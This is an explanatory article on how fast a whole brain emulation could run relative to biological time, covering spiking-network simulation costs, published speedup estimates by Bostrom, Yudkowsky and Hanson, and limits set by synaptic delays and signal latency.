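# Physical limits on how much faster than real time an emulated brain could run

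## What it means to run a brain emulation faster than real time

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human or any other mammal. An emulation runs faster than real time if the computer simulates one second of brain activity in less than a second, so that the emulated person lives through more time than passes outside the computer. Some writers on the future of technology have assumed speeds a thousand times that of a biological brain, and others a million times. There are also proposals to have emulated researchers work at such speeds on making advanced AI safe. Whether these speeds are achievable depends on hardware, physics, and how much biological detail the model must include, and nobody yet knows how much detail that is.

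### Emulation and simulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew the distinction the field still uses between a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. An emulation succeeds if its outward behaviour matches the original's, "possibly with a speed difference", so a model that runs a hundred times faster or slower than the original brain can still be an emulation.

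*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none, because it contains whatever in the brain stores such memories. The speed at which language models produce text is therefore not evidence about the speed of emulations.

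The same report requires an emulation to have at least a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, and a time resolution of microseconds or finer. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate emulation, and its faithfulness to the original has to be measured separately.

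### Neurons, spikes and delays

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical input from other neurons. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches and ends at synapses, the junctions where a spike affects the next cell. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike through one synapse, and processing these events is most of the work in simulating a brain.

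The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the count that Zanichelli and colleagues use, of which 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The number of synapses is less certain. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex. Neurons fire much less often than electronic components switch. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus typically show averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, though some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

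Spikes also travel slowly, at textbook speeds from under one metre per second in thin axons without an insulating sheath to around 100 metres per second in the thickest insulated ones. Crossing a synapse takes up to a millisecond or so more. Network models usually combine the travel and crossing times into one number per connection, the synaptic delay.

### Speed factor, subjective time and throughput

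The speed factor, S, is the simulated biological time divided by the computation's wall-clock time. At S = 100, a hundred simulated seconds pass in one real second. Many papers report the inverse, the real-time factor, which is smaller for faster runs. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-time factor of 0.044 for a small patch of cortex, which is S = 22.7. A model with as many neurons as a human brain ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so its S was about 0.015 to 0.008.

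Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by S. An emulated person lives a year in just under nine hours at S = 1,000 and in 32 seconds at S = 1,000,000. The person would not feel hurried, because every process in the model speeds up by the same factor, including whatever the brain uses to judge duration. They would notice the difference only by comparison with something outside the emulation, such as a wall clock, which would appear almost stopped. The term "subjective time" assumes that the emulation has experiences, a question that Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately set aside. A reader who doubts this can take the term to mean the amount of thinking and remembering the emulation does.

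Throughput is the total simulated time that all copies together produce per real second. A thousand copies of a researcher at S = 1 have a throughput of 1,000 and do a thousand researcher-years of work in a calendar year. But each copy has had only one year in which to follow a line of thought. If each idea depends on the one before it, the thousand copies finish no sooner than a single biological person. One mind at S = 1,000 has the same throughput but would complete a year-long line of thought in about nine hours.

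Throughput is easier to increase than speed. The patch of cortex that ran at S = 22.7 occupied four processors. Another four could run a second copy, which would double the throughput to about 45, but each copy would still run at 22.7. A computer's total operations per second are therefore not enough to determine how fast one mind would run. To run a model at speed S, a machine needs at least S times the operations per second that real time requires, and it must be able to apply them all to the same mind at once.

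### One cycle of a simulation

The patch of cortex is the Potjans-Diesmann model, or cortical microcircuit, which simulator developers have adopted as their common test. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons joined by about 300 million synapses, an average of 3,880 per neuron. The neurons are arranged in four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. The wiring is random within statistical rules derived from measurements in rats and cats. The neurons use the simplest spiking model, "leaky integrate-and-fire", which represents each neuron as a single voltage that drifts back to rest unless input pushes it over a threshold. They fire 3.2 times per second on average. The model does not meet the 2025 minimum for an emulation, because it copies no individual's wiring and gives its neurons no internal structure. The human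 brain also has some 1.1 million times as many neurons. The model is useful because everybody runs the same network and checks the output against the same statistics.

Simulators of this type are time-driven, meaning they repeatedly advance the whole network by a fixed timestep of biological time, which is 0.1 milliseconds for the microcircuit. Schöfmann and colleagues, who used machine-learning chips with memory beside each processor core, describe the work as a cycle of four phases.

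Each simulation step begins with the update phase, in which each core adds the input now due to its neurons, computes their new voltages and records which have crossed the threshold. All 77,169 neurons must be updated at every step, although at an average of 3.2 spikes per second each, only about 25 fire in any given tenth of a millisecond. In the collocate phase, the cores pack the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into short lists, which avoids sending tens of thousands of empty entries. The communicate phase then sends the lists to the other cores, because a neuron's targets may be on any of them.

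The last phase is delivery. Each core looks up every number it has received in a table of synapses, finds the target neurons it holds, and adds the strength of each synapse to the target's buffer. The buffer has one slot for each future timestep. A synapse with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds adds its contribution fifteen slots ahead, and the update phase reads it when the simulation reaches that timestep. With 25 spikes in a step and 3,880 synapses per neuron, each step involves roughly 96,000 such additions, scattered irregularly over memory. Delivery took the most time of the four phases in these runs and the neuron update took the least, so the machine spent most of its time moving small pieces of data and little of it solving the neuron equations.

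The minimum synaptic delay, the shortest time between a spike and its first effect on another neuron, sets the length of a simulation cycle. Neurons cannot influence each other within a cycle, so the cores can work independently until it ends. They must then exchange spikes, or they may compute a neuron's future without all of its input. In the microcircuit, the minimum delay equals the timestep, so the cores exchange spikes at every step, or 10,000 times per simulated second. Each complete cycle must therefore take no more than 100 microseconds to run in real time, or 100/S microseconds to run at S times real time. At S = 22.7, the limit is 4.4 microseconds.

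### How much biology the model must contain

All of this describes point neurons with one voltage each. A real neuron has branches, thousands of ion channels of many types, and a chemistry that changes over hours. How much of that detail an emulation needs is the largest unknown in the subject. Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", which is that below some level of detail, finer events make no functional difference. Software that emulates an old computer, for example, can reproduce its stored bits and ignore the currents in its transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom list the candidate levels and estimate how many operations per second each would require to emulate a human brain in real time.

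| Level | What the model tracks | Timesteps per simulated second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels and currents in parts of each neuron | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
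| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes in the cell | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

Each total is the number of things to track multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. The figures are rough, and the factors given for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹. The microcircuit benchmark, a level 4 model, takes ten times as many steps per second as the roadmap assumed. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at the start.

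One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later said in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the document was not a real roadmap. It dealt almost exclusively with scanning the brain's structure, he said, and did not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does. He called that problem fundamental to the question of levels. If he is right, the table lists options but gives no method for choosing among them. Eleven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe hardware requirements as radically uncertain and quote the roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. They hope to narrow this range through experiments in worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, where researchers can compare a model with recordings from much of the nervous system.

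They estimate two cases. The lower one uses simple synapses and integrate-and-fire neurons, which need 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The other gives every neuron five compartments with explicit ion channels, using equations that can need from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, and adds synapses whose strength varies with recent use. They conclude that emulating a human brain in real time would take a very large cluster of AI chips, but no larger than the biggest of 2025. Their example cluster could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts the usual requirement at 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses, which comes to about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for 86 billion neurons. An event-driven program, which computes a synapse only when a spike arrives,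 could cut the requirement by a few orders of magnitude, though by less if the network is dense and busy.

Neither case is an upper bound, because both leave out glial cells, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity. Without long-term plasticity, the emulated person could not form new memories, a severe handicap for research. The estimates also count only arithmetic. The human-scale model that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time used about 14,000 graphics processors, and Schons attributes its slowness to the connections between them.

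Extra detail slows an emulation in two ways. The first is by adding work to each timestep. From level 5 to level 8 in the table, the operations grow a hundred-thousandfold while the number of timesteps stays at 10,000 per second, and more processors can in principle share the extra work. The second is by requiring more timesteps, as happens at levels 9 and 10. A model has to sample a process more often than the process changes, or the numerical solution drifts away from the true one, and smaller structures usually change faster. The steps have to be computed in order, so S can be no higher than the length of a timestep divided by the wall-clock time the machine needs to compute it. A machine that needs one microsecond per step reaches S = 100 with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but only S = 1 with steps of one microsecond.

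This case is realistic, because the 2025 minimum is microsecond resolution or better. (Schons, a lead author of that report, asks in his own guide only for milliseconds or less.) If the microcircuit had to advance by one microsecond at a time and each step still took the 4.4 microseconds of the fast run, S would fall from 22.7 to 0.23, and the emulation would run more than four times slower than the living tissue. Some of the loss is avoidable, because cores that take many small steps within one minimum delay need to exchange spikes only at the end of it, but they still have to compute every step.

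## The claim that electronics could run a mind a million times faster

The figure of a million comes from comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. A neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most, while the transistors in a processor can switch billions of times a second. Axons carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while wires carry them at a large fraction of the speed of light. Proponents therefore argue that a machine doing the brain's computation with electronic parts would finish it about a million times sooner.

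Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used the argument in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that physics permits a brain that computes a million times faster than ours without being smaller or colder. He imagined a fast AI that has to wait about a week for a delivery of custom proteins. At a millionfold speedup, it would have more than 19,000 subjective years to think of a quicker way. Yudkowsky thought it implausible that anyone would scan and upgrade a human mind before building an AI, but the speed argument applies equally to an emulation.

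Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, put numbers on the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Neurons peak at about 200 spikes per second and a modern processor runs at about 2 billion clock cycles per second, a ratio of ten million. Communication would also be faster, by a factor that *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, rounds to about two million. Bostrom calls a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster, a speed superintelligence.

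He also pointed out that the brain's parts are so slow that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred operations in sequence. This is the best support for the argument. If a machine had to reproduce only those hundred steps per subjective second, a 2 GHz processor running at S = 1,000,000 would have 20 clock cycles for each.

Bostrom illustrates the advantage of fast signalling by comparing sizes. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can occupy only about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a machine that large would coordinate its most distant parts no faster than a biological brain does, because an exchange between them would still take 10 milliseconds.

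### Hanson's estimate and the "top cheap" speed

The economist Robin Hanson (2016) needed a speed estimate for *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of emulated workers, or "ems". The chapter *Scales* treats signalling and computing separately. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. If signal delay is the limiting factor, that ratio is the largest possible speedup for a brain-sized machine, and a smaller machine could be proportionally faster.

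Hanson notes that neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second (1.5 picoseconds), about ten billion times faster. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 such switching times, as he supposes, it would run about a million times faster than the brain. He thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using, since quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles.

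Hanson's figure of a million is an estimate of the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which the cost of running an em is still nearly proportional to its speed, rather than an absolute limit. Up to that speed, each subjective day costs about the same, because an em at S = 1,000 costs a thousand times as much per day as one at S = 1 but also lives a thousand times as many subjective days. Each subjective day costs more at higher speeds. Hanson expects costs to stay proportional from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster.

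At very slow speeds, an em's cost stops falling in proportion to its speed because of memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explained Hanson's reasoning that an em running half as fast needs half the computing hardware but just as much memory to hold its brain. Once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest sensible speed was a ten-billionth of human speed.

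Hanson's typical em runs at S = 1,000, much slower than the top cheap speed, for social and economic reasons. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so a slow worker's job would change before the worker's career was over. A forty-year career takes about 15 days at S = 1,000 but nearly five months at S = 100. Running much faster than S = 1,000 makes colleagues harder to reach, because two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. At S = 1,000 they can be up to 15 kilometres apart, which lets an em work with others across a whole city. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. At S = 1,000,000 they have to be within 15 metres of each other. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than most.

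His figures of a thousand and a million are therefore estimates of different things. A thousand is his guess at the speed most ems would choose, and it assumes that much higher speeds are available at no extra cost per thought.

### How many transistor operations a neuron needs

Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares a processor's clock rate with a neuron's peak firing rate, but neither rate measures how fast the processor or the neuron does its job. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that the average human neuron fires only about 0.1 to 2 times a second, after correcting for electrodes' tendency to miss quiet cells. If Bostrom had used that average, his ratio would have risen to between one billion and twenty billion, with no change in either the brain or the processor. A neuron that stays silent for a second is still adding up its input, and exactly when it next fires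 can matter.

The cortical microcircuit gives a rough estimate of how many transistor operations correspond to one spike. Its neurons fire 3.2 times per second, or once every 312 milliseconds. Updating a simple neuron over that interval takes 1,250 to 12,500 operations, at 4 to 40 per simulated millisecond. In that time the neuron also receives an average of one spike through each of its 3,880 synapses, and each spike received requires at least one addition. The total is 5,000 to 16,000 arithmetic operations per spike fired. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier contains some 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each. If every operation used a circuit of that size, one spike would correspond to 100 million to 330 million transistor operations. The true number may be several times lower because adders are smaller and not every transistor switches each time, but this count excludes fetching data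 from memory. Neurons with explicit ion channels need far more operations.

Defenders of the argument reply that the total doesn't matter, because most of these operations can happen at once. They say speed is limited by the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a cautious version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allowed 1,000 transistor operations per spike, assumed neurons that spike a hundred times a second, and concluded that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. Some readers objected that a spike takes vastly more than a thousand transistor operations, as the count above confirms. One defender answered that the thousand must refer to successive clock cycles, with any number of transistors working in each. On that reading, a 1 GHz clock gives the 10,000-fold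 speedup.

The reply is right about parallel work, and a thousand cycles is more than a simple neuron needs. A circuit that adds 3,880 inputs in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, needs 12 rounds. With a few more operations for the voltage and the threshold, about 15 operations must run one after another. At eight clock cycles each, which is typical for a floating-point multiplication, they take 120 cycles, or 60 billionths of a second at 2 GHz.

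The weak point is the assumption of a hundred steps per second. The microcircuit needs 10,000 steps per simulated second, and the whole chain of operations has to finish within each step. At 60 billionths of a second per step, a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron and no communication delay would reach S ≈ 1,700. Simpler arithmetic that took one cycle per operation would raise this to about 13,000. An average neuron receives only 1.2 spikes per step, so a clever design might shorten the chain further, but it would still have to handle moments when many inputs arrive together. At a thousand cycles per timestep, the two authors' own 1 GHz clock gives S = 100.

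Hanson's estimate has a similar problem. His 10,000 switching times of 1.5 picoseconds add up to 15 billionths of a second, which is only 30 clock cycles at 2 GHz, because signals in a processor pass through a long series of switches in each cycle. The complex programs that run in 10,000 cycles need 10,000 clock cycles, not switching times. That takes 5 microseconds at 2 GHz, so the emulation would be 4,000 times faster than a neuron that reacts in 20 milliseconds, not a million times faster. Even that assumes a program can skip over the 20 milliseconds in one computation. If the emulation has to advance by tenths of a millisecond, each step at S = 1,000,000 can last only 100 picoseconds, a fifth of a clock cycle at 2 GHz.

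### What sharing a circuit costs

All these figures assume a separate circuit for each neuron. Ordinary computers have far fewer arithmetic circuits than a brain has neurons, so each circuit must emulate many neurons in turn. If a 2 GHz circuit takes ten cycles to update one neuron, ignoring synapses, it can emulate 20,000 neurons in real time, 20 at S = 1,000 and one at S = 20,000. Emulating 86 billion neurons would take about 4 million such circuits in real time and 4 billion at S = 1,000.

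Hanson expects cost to be proportional to speed over a wide range because of this exchange of neurons for speed. At higher speeds each circuit simulates fewer neurons, so the machine needs more circuits, but each circuit does as much useful work as before. The range ends when each circuit simulates only one neuron. In this example that happens at S = 20,000, and adding circuits of the same kind would not make the neuron run any faster.

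A shared circuit also has to fetch each neuron's data from memory before working on it. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gave figures for the A100, a graphics processor that runs at 1.41 billion clock cycles a second. Reading data takes about 30 cycles from the chip's nearest cache and 200 to 350 from the next. The A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and around 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A simulation that needed even one of the smallest for each 0.1-millisecond timestep could not exceed S = 22 on that chip. Erdil estimated from such delays that a typical language model of the time could produce about 50 words or word fragments in sequence per second, not far from human reading speed. He concluded that total computing capacity is a better basis than clock speed for comparing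 machines with people.

In the discussion below the post, a critic of the comparison pointed out that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but a language model producing 50 word fragments per second writes only about 20 times faster than a person types. Speed at a simple operation is therefore a poor guide to speed at a task made of many dependent operations. A defender of the comparison replied that the interval between a neuron's spikes isn't the timescale of any useful thinking either, so both rates in the ratio overstate the speed of thinking. That is fair, but the ratio holds only if thinking takes about as many clock cycles in sequence as it takes spikes, and the chain of 15 operations per timestep suggests that an emulation needs many more cycles.

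Erdil's preference for total capacity also goes too far for a single mind, because capacity measures throughput. A millionfold speedup still requires a minimum capacity. Schons's range of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second in real time becomes 10²³ to 10²⁴ at S = 1,000,000, at least several hundred times the capacity of the example cluster for 2025. Merkle's much older estimate, scaled up from the work of the retina, was 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. By that estimate, the same cluster would have enough capacity for a millionfold speedup, but Merkle was estimating the useful work a brain does, which may be much less than the work of emulating its neurons.

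### A circuit for every synapse

An engineer who works on AI accelerators replied to Erdil by proposing a design in which every connection in a network has its own multiplier, as every connection in the brain has its own synapse. He assumed that the brain runs at one or two thousand cycles per second. A multiplier that did one multiplication per clock cycle at 1.755 GHz, the speed of an H100, a later graphics processor, would be one to two million times faster. He calculated that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 contains. By the same method, the 164 trillion synapses of the human neocortex would need as many multipliers as 290 million H100s contain.

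His more detailed calculation gives a lower speed. He allowed ten clock cycles for each layer of a network and found that a millionfold speedup would need a 10 GHz clock, or 6.25 GHz if the time saved by faster wiring went to computing. At the H100's clock rate, ten cycles per layer comes to about 180,000 times the speed of a brain that passes through a thousand layers a second. This is the strongest argument in the exchange for speeds far above a thousand times real time. But each layer in his calculation is only one multiplication and a simple activation function, and the network does not have to be computed in 0.1-millisecond timesteps.

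Erdil objected that such a machine would be too large. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light needs several microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a clock signal that had to reach every part could tick no more than about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the assumed rate of the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would put the whole machine on one clock, and that thousands of separate chips with optical links could each run at full speed. Separate clocks would remove that limit, but the delay between chips would still slow any computation that depends on a distant result. Erdil also allowed that at such low clock rates the chips might give off so little heat that engineers could make the machine smaller by stacking them in three dimensions.

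The signal-speed ratio depends on size in the same way. Hanson's upper figure of 300 million comes from the slowest nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 metres per second. An emulation has to keep all its signals in step, so the fastest fibres, at 120 metres per second, set the limit, and their ratio is only 1.25 million. Synapses add some delay in a real brain, so the machine could run slightly faster than this ratio implies. About a million is therefore a reasonable upper figure for a machine no larger than a brain, with a dedicated circuit for each neuron and synapse and enough cooling to run them all at once. A larger machine has longer wires and loses speed in proportion.

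The amount of cooling needed is in dispute. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* defends Yudkowsky's view that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires. It responds to Jacob Cannell, who argues that synapses do a kind of analog multiplication, so comparing them to simple binary switches is wrong.

Even an engineer who could build the compact machine might not want to. The accelerator designer expected nobody to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power. At S = 1,000,000, a synapse in the microcircuit that receives 3.2 spikes per biological second handles 3.2 million per real second, so a 1.755 GHz multiplier dedicated to that synapse would be idle 99.8% of the time. Hanson's top cheap speed can be as high as a million only if designers find a way to share those idle circuits without adding delay,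 or make them so cheap that leaving them idle doesn't matter.

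## How synaptic delays and the speed of light limit speed

If an emulated brain is too large for one processor, spikes must travel between processors, and they cannot travel faster than light. At speed factor S, each spike must arrive within the delay on the brain's own connection divided by S, so a delay of 0.1 milliseconds leaves 0.1/S milliseconds for delivery. This limits S no matter how fast the processors do arithmetic.

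### Why delays let processors work independently

As in the microcircuit's simulation cycle, processors can work independently for one minimum synaptic delay. Suppose two processors each simulate half of a network whose minimum delay is 0.1 milliseconds, and they have exchanged all spikes up to 5.0 milliseconds of simulated time. A neuron in the left half that fires just after 5.0 cannot affect the right half before 5.1, so the right-hand processor can compute that tenth of a millisecond without the left half's new spikes. At 5.1 it has to wait for them.

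Engineers use the same principle to simulate computer networks and other systems whose parts affect each other after a delay. Their general method, parallel discrete-event simulation, divides a system among processors that send each other time-stamped events. Lookahead is the stretch of simulated time that a processor can safely compute before it needs information from the others. It comes from synaptic delays in a simulated brain, just as it comes from the time a packet takes to cross the links between different processors' shares of a simulated computer network.

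Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, credit the minimum-delay rule for spiking networks to a 2005 paper by Morrison and colleagues. NEST, a widely used simulator, uses the rule in two ways, according to the *Running simulations* page of its manual. It advances each neuron through the whole minimum delay at once, which keeps the neuron's data in the processor's fast cache, and it exchanges spikes between processes only once per minimum delay.

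*Parallel network simulations with NEURON* (2006) describes a similar scheme for NEURON, a simulator of cells with detailed branches. The interval between spike exchanges is the shortest delay between neurons on different processors. Shorter delays within a processor don't shorten this interval, because those spikes need no message. The lookahead therefore depends on how the programmer divides the brain among processors.

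Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, divide the minimum delay by the timestep to get a "coupling ratio", the number of steps that processors can take between exchanges. They associate a low ratio with poor strong scaling, meaning that adding processors does little to speed up the same simulation. The cortical microcircuit has a ratio of 1 because its minimum delay equals its timestep. Shortening the timestep to one microsecond without changing the minimum delay would raise the ratio to 100. This applies only to chemical synapses, since gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between some neurons, have no delay and give no lookahead.

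### The limit set by one exchange

Consider two neurons, A and B, on different processors. Each excites the other through a synapse with delay d, strongly enough to make it fire as soon as the spike takes effect. If A fires at simulated time 0, B fires at d and A fires again at 2d. On the machine, the processor that holds B cannot compute B's response until it learns of A's spike, which takes an exchange time t. The message back to A takes another t. The machine therefore needs at least 2t of real time to simulate 2d of biological time, so

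S ≤ d / t

The exchange time t includes preparing the message, sending it and reading it. Any computation that has to wait for the message reduces S further. The bound doesn't depend on how detailed the model neurons are. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) makes the related point that the simulation cycle's progress depends on the spikes passing between neurons, not on the level of detail inside each one.

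Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or one metre every 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The table gives the resulting limits for the microcircuit's minimum delay of 0.1 milliseconds and for a delay of 1 millisecond.

| Time for one exchange | Example | Highest S with a 0.1 ms delay | Highest S with a 1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | One hop between supercomputer nodes | 100 | 1,000 |
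| 250 nanoseconds | Light through 50 m of fibre | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 nanoseconds | Light through 10 cm of fibre | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Current machines achieve latencies close to one microsecond. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report a measured latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer on which they simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. If a spike has to take effect within 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, that hop limits S to 93. The team's fastest routing scheme forwards spikes through a three-dimensional arrangement of processes, where a message can need up to three hops. Three hops take at least 3.2 microseconds, which reduces the limit to 31. Most of the time in each hop goes on handling the message rather than covering distance, since light would travel more than 200 metres through fibre in 1.07 microseconds.

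If any two processors might have to exchange a spike within 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, a millionfold speedup would leave them 0.1 nanoseconds. Light travels 2 centimetres through fibre or 3 centimetres through empty space in that time, so the whole machine would have to be much smaller than a brain.

Few spikes have to arrive that quickly. In the LineShine model, delays ranged from 1 to 354 timesteps and averaged 75.7. The program first sends the spikes that must leave in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send others early. Together with sending each process mainly the spikes it needs, this made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than a version that used standard routines for exchanging data among all processes. The longer delays ease the load on the network, but they don't raise the bound, because a single connection with a one-step delay between two processors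 forces them to exchange data at every step.

### Guessing ahead

A simulator can sometimes pass this limit by guessing. Since most neurons are silent at any given step, a processor can assume that no urgent spike is on its way, compute ahead and correct its results if the guess was wrong. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, added this method to an existing simulator, CORTEX. Their program records each neuron's recent states. When a spike arrives late, the program restores the receiving neuron to its state before the spike should have taken effect and recomputes the steps since. If the neuron now fires at a step where it was silent before, the program sends the missing spike. If it no longer fires at a step where it did before, the program sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the mistaken input from the target neurons.

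The processors then need a full synchronization only every 20 timesteps, which was the best interval the team found. Longer intervals caused many more corrections without saving any more time. On a model of marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons, the method ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the original simulator. On the microcircuit, the speedup was at most 10%, and performance fell as the team added nodes, because more spikes arrived too late.

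These gains came at low speeds. The fastest marmoset run took 13 seconds to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity (S ≈ 0.12). Guessing gets harder as S rises, because a message that takes the same real time arrives later in simulated time. At S = 1,000, a one-microsecond message arrives ten timesteps after the spike that caused it. Each microcircuit neuron receives about 1.2 spikes per step, so most neurons would probably have to redo some work unless nearly all delays were longer than ten steps. Guessing also doesn't help when two neurons keep making each other fire, as A and B do, because every guess that the other stayed silent would be wrong.

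### Distant regions have longer delays

The limit of 400 for 50 metres of fibre applies if a spike due within 0.1 milliseconds might have to cross the whole machine. In a brain, short delays are mostly found on short connections. Lober and colleagues cite measurements from macaque monkeys in which signals between visual areas travelled at an average of about 3.5 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes 8.6 milliseconds to cover 30 millimetres. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (2015) describes a model in which the average delay between two areas is the distance between them divided by the conduction speed.

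A machine can take advantage of this by keeping the brain's layout. Suppose it is k times as large as the brain, so that neurons a distance s apart in the brain are ks apart in the machine. A biological signal covers the distance in s divided by the axon's speed, and the machine's signal covers it in ks divided by the wire's speed. When the first time is divided by the second, s cancels out:

S ≤ wire speed / (k × axon speed)

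A small brain and a large one therefore have the same limit if k is the same. At k = 1 the machine is the size of a brain, and at k = 100 it is about 17 metres long. The fastest axons that run between processors set the limit. *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maximum signal speed of 60 metres per second for the white matter that connects distant parts of the cortex. The fastest nerve fibres of any kind reach about 120 metres per second.

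| Axon speed | Highest S at k = 1 | Highest S at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s, average between macaque visual areas | 57 million | 570,000 |
| 60 m/s, maximum assumed for white matter | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
| 120 m/s, fastest nerve fibres | 1.7 million | 17,000 |

A machine 50 metres long is roughly 300 times the length of a brain. Keeping the brain's layout in such a machine raises its limit from 400 times real time to about 11,000, for axons that conduct at 60 metres per second. Shrinking the machine would raise the limit further, but would also make the heat harder to remove.

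These figures include only the time signals spend travelling along wires. Each message also takes time to handle at both ends, and that time is the same however far apart the processors are. Handling time matters most between neighbouring processors, because dividing a sheet of cortex between them separates some neurons that are close together and joined by short delays. If the shortest of these delays is 0.1 milliseconds and a message takes 100 nanoseconds to handle, S cannot exceed 1,000, however small the machine is.

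### Waiting for every processor or only for neighbours

Most large simulations synchronize globally. At the end of each interval, every processor waits until all the others have finished and exchanged their spikes. The slowest processor therefore determines how long each cycle takes.

Lober and colleagues found that processes on conventional supercomputers spend more time waiting for each other than exchanging data. When they ran the macaque visual cortex model on 16 to 128 processes, communication took much longer than the same exchanges did in benchmarks run on their own. The difference came from large variations in how long each process needed for its share of the work, so faster network links would have saved little.

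Lober and colleagues' remedy uses the difference between short and long delays. Conventional simulators assign neurons to processes in turn to balance the work. This puts neighbouring neurons on different processes, so all processes have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds. Lober and colleagues instead assign each cortical area to its own process. In their example, the shortest delay between areas is 1 millisecond, so global exchanges happen only every tenth cycle. Processes also spend less time waiting for each other, because fast and slow cycles partly average out over ten cycles.

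A human cortical area wouldn't fit on a single process. If 16 billion cortical neurons are divided among about a hundred areas, each area has some 160 million. LineShine held an average of 4.7 million neurons per node, so an area would need about 34 nodes. Lober and colleagues' scheme allows for this: nodes within an area exchange spikes frequently, and the whole machine does so less often. But those 34 nodes would have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds, so LineShine's hop latency would still limit S to 93.

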